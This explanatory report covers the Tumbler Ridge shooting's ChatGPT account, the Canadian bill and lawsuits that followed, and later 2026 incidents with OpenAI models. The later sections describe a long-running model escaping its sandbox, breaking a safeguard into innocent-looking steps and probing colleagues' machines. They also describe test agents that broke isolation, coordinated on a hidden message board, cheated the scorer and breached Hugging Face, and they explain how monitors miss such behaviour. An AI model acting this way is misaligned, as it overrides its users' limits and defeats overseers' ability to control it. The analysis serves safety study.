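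Bruno (2026), a cybersecurity specialist, takes a position between them in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* He argues that a blanket reporting rule would overwhelm the police and threaten privacy, but that nobody can tell whether a safety system works if its threshold is secret. He also cautions against assuming that ChatGPT caused the attack or that one report would certainly have prevented it.

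### Bill C-34

The federal government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, the bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and place new duties on social media and AI chatbot services. Two earlier bills on online harms had failed to become law.

Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the parts that bear on a case like this one:

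- If a user expresses an intention to commit an act that could cause death or serious bodily harm, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.
- The company must take adequate measures to reduce the risk that the chatbot encourages such acts.
- The company must publish a digital safety plan that includes its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police of a risk of death or serious bodily harm, with statistics on the notifications it has made.
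- The Act would not require companies to search proactively for harmful content.

The summary lists no duty to report a threat to the police. The words "if any" suggest that a company could comply by stating that it has no criteria for reporting threats. On this point the bill is closer to Geist's proposal than to Eby's request. But GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, notes that the commission could issue guidance on when services should contact law enforcement. Such guidance could gradually produce a common standard without a fixed legal rule.

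The published statistics would let outsiders track the number of referrals from year to year, but not how many were mistaken. The bill could also help by letting the commission give accredited researchers access to companies' data. Much would still depend on regulations the government has yet to write, including those that set how many users a service must have before the duties apply.

The rule on interrupting a conversation has limits too. A classifier would have to recognise from ambiguous text that a user had expressed an intention, with the same problem of rare cases. A mistaken interruption does much less harm than a mistaken police report, so a company could reasonably use a lower threshold for it, but an interruption would not warn anyone else.

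British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province wanted, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). After the *Mother Jones* report, she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies and the people who run them could be held accountable. Fraser's office replied that criminal law already applies equally to technology companies.

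Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, also saw no need for new offences. He told The Canadian Press that existing offences and the duties in C-34 would give police and prosecutors adequate tools. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address the issue that autumn, but CityNews could not establish whether he meant C-34 or a separate law (*Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). C-34 was still before Parliament at the end of September.

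### The lawsuits

The first lawsuits came within weeks. In March the mother of a girl wounded by the attacker sued OpenAI in British Columbia's Supreme Court, alleging that ChatGPT had helped with the planning and that the company had failed to notify the authorities (Patriquin, 2026, *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI*). Other families sued in April. On 2 September teachers, students and a principal filed more complaints in a federal court in California, accusing the company of a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*).

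British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI and Altman in California on 21 September. They want damages to cover the emergency response and a replacement school, and changes to ChatGPT's safety measures. As well as the missing police report, their complaint criticises the Model Spec for telling ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" when a user's purpose was unclear. It also alleges that OpenAI added a firm rule against violence only in December 2025, six months after it banned the user's account.

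By November, OpenAI faced 41 suits in the California court and had asked the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to dismiss them all. It had also asked for the cases to go to Canada, where the victims and many of the witnesses are (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*). Infobae's report on the November motion lists the company's main arguments:

- The First Amendment to the United States Constitution, which protects free speech, covers conversations with chatbots.
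- Neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, so a therapist's duty to protect other people does not apply.
- ChatGPT is a changing online service and not a product, so the law on defective products does not apply either.
- None of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November.

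The debate over whether OpenAI had a duty to report the user centers on a comparison with therapists. Field (2026) explains in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that psychotherapists can be required to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats of violence. A therapist knows each patient, can ask questions and has far fewer people to assess, so a credible threat is much easier to recognize than it is among a billion chatbot users. This difference supports OpenAI's view that it should not have the same duty for everyone who types something alarming. It is less persuasive for a user whose account the company had closed after its automated system flagged them and employees reviewed them, because by then OpenAI was deciding about one person.

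The message figures show how hard it would have been to predict this particular attack, but the absence of the school's name would not rule out a referral under OpenAI's new policy. The company made its criteria more flexible because a dangerous user may never name a target. Falling use is also ambiguous, since a user could be losing interest in the chatbot or could no longer need or trust it.

### Access to the conversations

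For most of 2026, the public had only selected passages and competing descriptions of the conversations. OpenAI gave the records to the RCMP after the attack, but Sharma said the company had refused to share them with the provincial government (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The police said every company they had asked for information had complied.

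British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies, its practices and details of the attacker's interactions with its products. OpenAI did not comply, so the commissioner's office opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce the information in September. In October OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

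This inquiry concerns how ChatGPT used personal information in its answers and whether those answers could influence a person's behaviour. It could therefore examine the model's answers to the user before and after the ban, which a referral rule does not cover. It is separate from the earlier Canadian investigation into consent for training.

In the California suits, OpenAI asked Corley to keep the full chat history sealed. The province and the school district objected that this would hide more than 4,000 pages with over 29,000 messages, and proposed redacting only the sensitive passages. OpenAI had put the total at more than 10,000 messages. The reason for the difference is unclear, but one count may include ChatGPT's answers and the other only the user's messages.

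Judge Corley rejected most of OpenAI's request for secrecy on 3 December. The company had cited the continuing police investigation, privacy in British Columbia, and an American law on stored communications. According to Infobae, she accepted none of these reasons. No Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy, the RCMP had taken no position, and the press had already published some of the relevant information. She allowed the parties to withhold only one person's name and practical instructions for making explosives or other weapons.

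Corley ordered the plaintiffs' complaints to be made public with only those redactions by 8 December. She allowed more time for the full chat history, giving the two sides seven days to discuss which passages to remove and another 14 to submit a joint request. A hearing on whether to move the cases to British Columbia was scheduled for 17 December.

The plaintiffs chose which passages to quote in their complaints, so the full history would be much better evidence of what OpenAI's reviewers could have seen. Readers could compare it with the "credible and imminent" standard, although they would find it hard to set aside what happened later. They would still lack the files of other users who wrote similar things in June 2025 and never hurt anyone. Without those files, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how many people the company would have reported to the police under a lower threshold.

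## OpenAI's long-running model: learning from failures in limited use

When OpenAI reviewed Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, it had to judge what a user might do. In 2026 it also had to learn from what its own models did while only its staff were using or testing them.

One of these models could work alone for very long periods. Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A limited number of employees used the model under monitoring. On 20 July, OpenAI reported that these employees had seen the model fail in ways that pre-release evaluations had missed, and that the company had suspended access until it could fix the problems.

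### What the staff saw

Earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user when they met a restriction. The long-running model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its code can reach.

In one case the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. It had instructions to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour looking for a way out of the sandbox, found one and published the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and a series of record-setting entries used it. One came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which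 another company was testing at the time. The disclosure did no obvious damage, but OpenAI couldn't undo it.

Persistence makes such failures hard to find in short tests. Suppose each attempt to get past a restriction has an independent 1% chance of success. A model that gives up after two attempts will succeed about 2% of the time, and one that makes 200 attempts about 87%. An evaluation that ends after a few minutes would make the two models look equally safe.

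In another case, the model noticed that other systems had private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to get them. A safeguard blocked the attempt, so the model worked around it in steps that each looked acceptable. Checks on single actions are weak against this approach, as they were against GTG-1002, the espionage group that divided its attack into innocent-looking tasks. The model wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was avoiding the safeguard.

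OpenAI did not say how many sessions its employees had run or how many had gone wrong, so readers can't tell how common these failures were.

### What changed before the model returned

OpenAI used the failures to write new evaluations. It wanted them to resemble real tasks in content and length, since its older tests suited models that worked for shorter periods. A test based on the speedrun, for example, could give the model several hours of work and then show it a document that contradicts the user's instructions. OpenAI says that improvements on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use, but it published no figures for the evaluation results or for behaviour in real use.

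The model had become worse at remembering its instructions as a task went on, so OpenAI also trained it to remember them better. This may help when a model loses track of what the user asked, but it is less likely to help in a case like the private solutions, where the model knew it was avoiding a safeguard and continued anyway.

The new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the work and continues it if the alarm was false. This relies on the judgment of a user who wants the task finished and may approve it too easily. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less. OpenAI says the change did not weaken the safeguards, but it gave no rate of false alarms or missed violations from before or after the change.

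### The replay and the weeks that followed

OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and letting the model work through them again. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access for staff.

OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or the share that the monitor caught. Even a good score is imprecise when the set is small. If the monitor caught 17 of 20 cases, for example, its true success rate on similar cases could plausibly be from 62% to 97%. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, because its answers vary and OpenAI could not recreate the conditions perfectly.

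Some of the missed actions were more worrying than their rating implied. In one, the model explored computers on OpenAI's network without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach some belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Neither action did much harm, though in the second case that was partly luck.

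A larger replay would still say little about new failures, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards after studying these same cases. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the kinds of failure its designers have seen and 40% of other kinds. A replay would give it a score of about 95%. If 70% of future failures are of a new kind, it will catch only 56.5% of them:

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 40% = 56.5%

OpenAI could estimate the lower figure by withholding some kinds of failure from the people who build the monitor and using them only in the final test. The jailbreak tests in *Rapid Response* and Google's tests of its probes both did this.

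OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since staff regained access. This is better evidence than the replay because the model was doing new work. But even if limited use produced one serious case every eight weeks on average, the chance of seeing none in four weeks would be about 61%.

The claim also depends on what the company could see. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risk, later examined OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on 21 July. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that they found flaws agents could in principle have used to escape monitoring, and estimated that only 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's stronger internal agents was eligible for it. The estimate covers many models, so the share for the long-running model may have been higher or lower.

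### The attack on Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, its investigators connected agents from its cybersecurity tests to an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents' activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. They got past both restrictions and shared what they learned on an improvised message board. Then they looked for the test's answers on other companies' systems.

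OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report that OpenAI published with it give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
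| 4–5 July | The agents' activity disables an internal service, and OpenAI takes it offline for repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and build a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the breach |
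| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI therefore had evidence of the behaviour about six weeks before the attack. In early July its responders repaired the flaws the agents had used, but the models still tended to look for others. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

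Employees recognised a pattern in the long-running model's failures and stopped using the model. People in different teams saw parts of the pattern in the test agents but treated them as security faults. The observations were similar, but only those of the long-running model led to a change in training before serious harm occurred.

The investigation found two likely contributors. One was that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and those that spent more effort on reasoning were more likely to join the discussion.

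The other cause was training. OpenAI reviewed records of the models' reasoning and found that attempts to probe the computing environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. In some cases the model had earned a reward by cheating, which made it more likely to cheat again. User ratings can create the same problem, but here the faulty reward came from an automatic grader rather than a person who liked the answer. OpenAI had the evidence in its records during training, but nobody searched for it in time.

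After the attack, OpenAI built another evaluation based on an incident. It measured how often a model compromised the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate could be more than 100 times lower with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt, which supports its view that its products are much safer than its test environment. But if the starting rate was high, even a hundredfold reduction could leave many cases in a product with so many users.

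Outsiders could check more of this incident than of the long-running model. Two METR employees and one Redwood employee spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. OpenAI says its scorer didn't work the way the agents believed, so the extra effort gained them nothing.

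The outside analysis ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, criticizes the company's report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees'. The accompanying blog post does quote the models. The employees' reasoning would be more useful than the models' for judging OpenAI's process, because the mistake on 27 June was human.

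### Pauses, safety cases and a withheld model

OpenAI first stopped the affected tests and shut down the research model. On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It cited both the attack and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety framework.

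OpenAI acknowledged in the post that monitoring had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. If the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would make the decision of 27 June harder to repeat, because the teams must now pause when in doubt. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computing it covered.

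The new controls didn't prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. Before resuming on 1 October, it had teams of its own agents try to break out of the strengthened environment. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found no easy way to get online without its monitors detecting it, which doesn't rule out harder ways. This is still a better test than a replay because the agents were looking for new failures. Its main limit is that a more capable model may find routes that today's models can't.

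OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, also proposes requiring people to argue for safety in structured documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for now and doubts that it can soon make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

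According to 卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the procedure would work like this:

- The training team writes the case, which covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.
- Another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the team has to reply.
- Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
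- If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run stops automatically.
- After a serious incident, OpenAI investigates the cause and publishes its findings.

A dissenting report on the long-running model could have been useful. If the team claimed that its monitor would catch serious violations and offered the replay as proof, the dissenter could object that the replay contained only known failures. However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use by staff or the public. The long-running model's failures came to light when staff used it.

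By 18 November OpenAI had partly closed this gap. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and use by the public, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use of models with tools. The company had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Withholding a finished model was a change in practice from April 2025, when the company released an update to GPT-4o despite some testers' unease.

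At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that every company should have to show that its safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed level of capability. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave each token that came next. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The figure depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, which makes companies hard to compare. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges this difficulty, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code.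 For the first level, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

### When learning from failures stops working

OpenAI concluded that the long-running model supported its case for releasing models in steps. Some alignment researchers reject that case when applied to the most dangerous systems. They accept that engineers usually improve a design by trying it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, but argue that this fails if the problem stays hidden or the first failure is too severe to survive.

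Training can itself hide problems. Suppose a model commits 100 serious violations a month and the monitor detects 60 of them. The company trains the model to avoid whatever the monitor detects, until the monitor detects only six. The company can't tell from this count whether the total has fallen to 46, with the 40 undetected violations unaffected, or is still 100 because the model has learned to commit the other 54 where the monitor can't detect them. OpenAI's September guidelines address this risk by hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, so that training doesn't teach the model to leave its intentions out of its reasoning.

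Critics of this argument reply that iteration can partly succeed. The same training can fix some faults and hide others, and seeing a failure early gives researchers time to find a better technique. If each round of limited use exposes half of the remaining faults, 12.5% will be left after three rounds, compared with 73% if each round exposes a tenth. A company in the second situation still learns something, but it needs many more rounds, and it may not get them if one of the remaining faults is catastrophic.

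The sceptics answer that companies already have commercial reasons to fix the faults they can see, so the danger comes mostly from faults they can't see. OpenAI's experience gives each side some support. The long-running model's failures were visible, and they led to a new kind of monitoring that might not otherwise have existed by July. The test agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, but the attack went ahead because the right people didn't read the records or understand them. A model that concealed its reasoning would have been harder to stop.

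The attack also weakens the assumption that restricting who can use a model limits the harm it can do. Nobody outside OpenAI had access to the research model, yet its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face could recover by replacing credentials and repairing its servers. Keeping a model inside the company is a safe way to learn only if the model can't get out, and OpenAI was still finding out whether it could.

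In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi argues that a company can be bolder when it keeps control of a model, because it has better options if something goes wrong. He supports releasing models in steps for now, but only if the company also uses what it sees to decide when to stop. By this standard, OpenAI's pauses are the most encouraging part of its 2026 record, though most of them followed an incident. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to what he asks for, because it came before release.

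### What incident reports let outsiders verify

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model's failures voluntarily, but some laws require companies to report certain incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies that sign it can meet this duty. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act adds a similar duty from 1 January 2027.

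These reports go to officials. California exempts them from public-records requests and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, so readers will be able to learn roughly how many incidents companies reported but won't be able to check a particular company's explanation. Officials can compare a company's report with its public statements and ask why the company reported late or not at all.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the EU and Californian rules. Its risk procedures apply to models OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to those it uses internally, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. Both the long-running model and the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack were internal. If OpenAI decides which internal cases count, outsiders can't treat the absence of a report as evidence that nothing happened.

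A company also can't report a problem it hasn't recognised. On 27 June OpenAI's responders knew about the message board but didn't think it serious enough to stop the test, so they would probably not have reported it either. Hugging Face, by contrast, noticed the intrusion and disclosed it before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

People affected by an agent's actions can therefore provide a check that a company's own report can't. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Each can compare OpenAI's account with its own records, and may find activity that the company missed. They will find it harder to check the repairs. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed the flaws they found in the safeguards it was using,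 but the two groups had not verified this when they published their findings.
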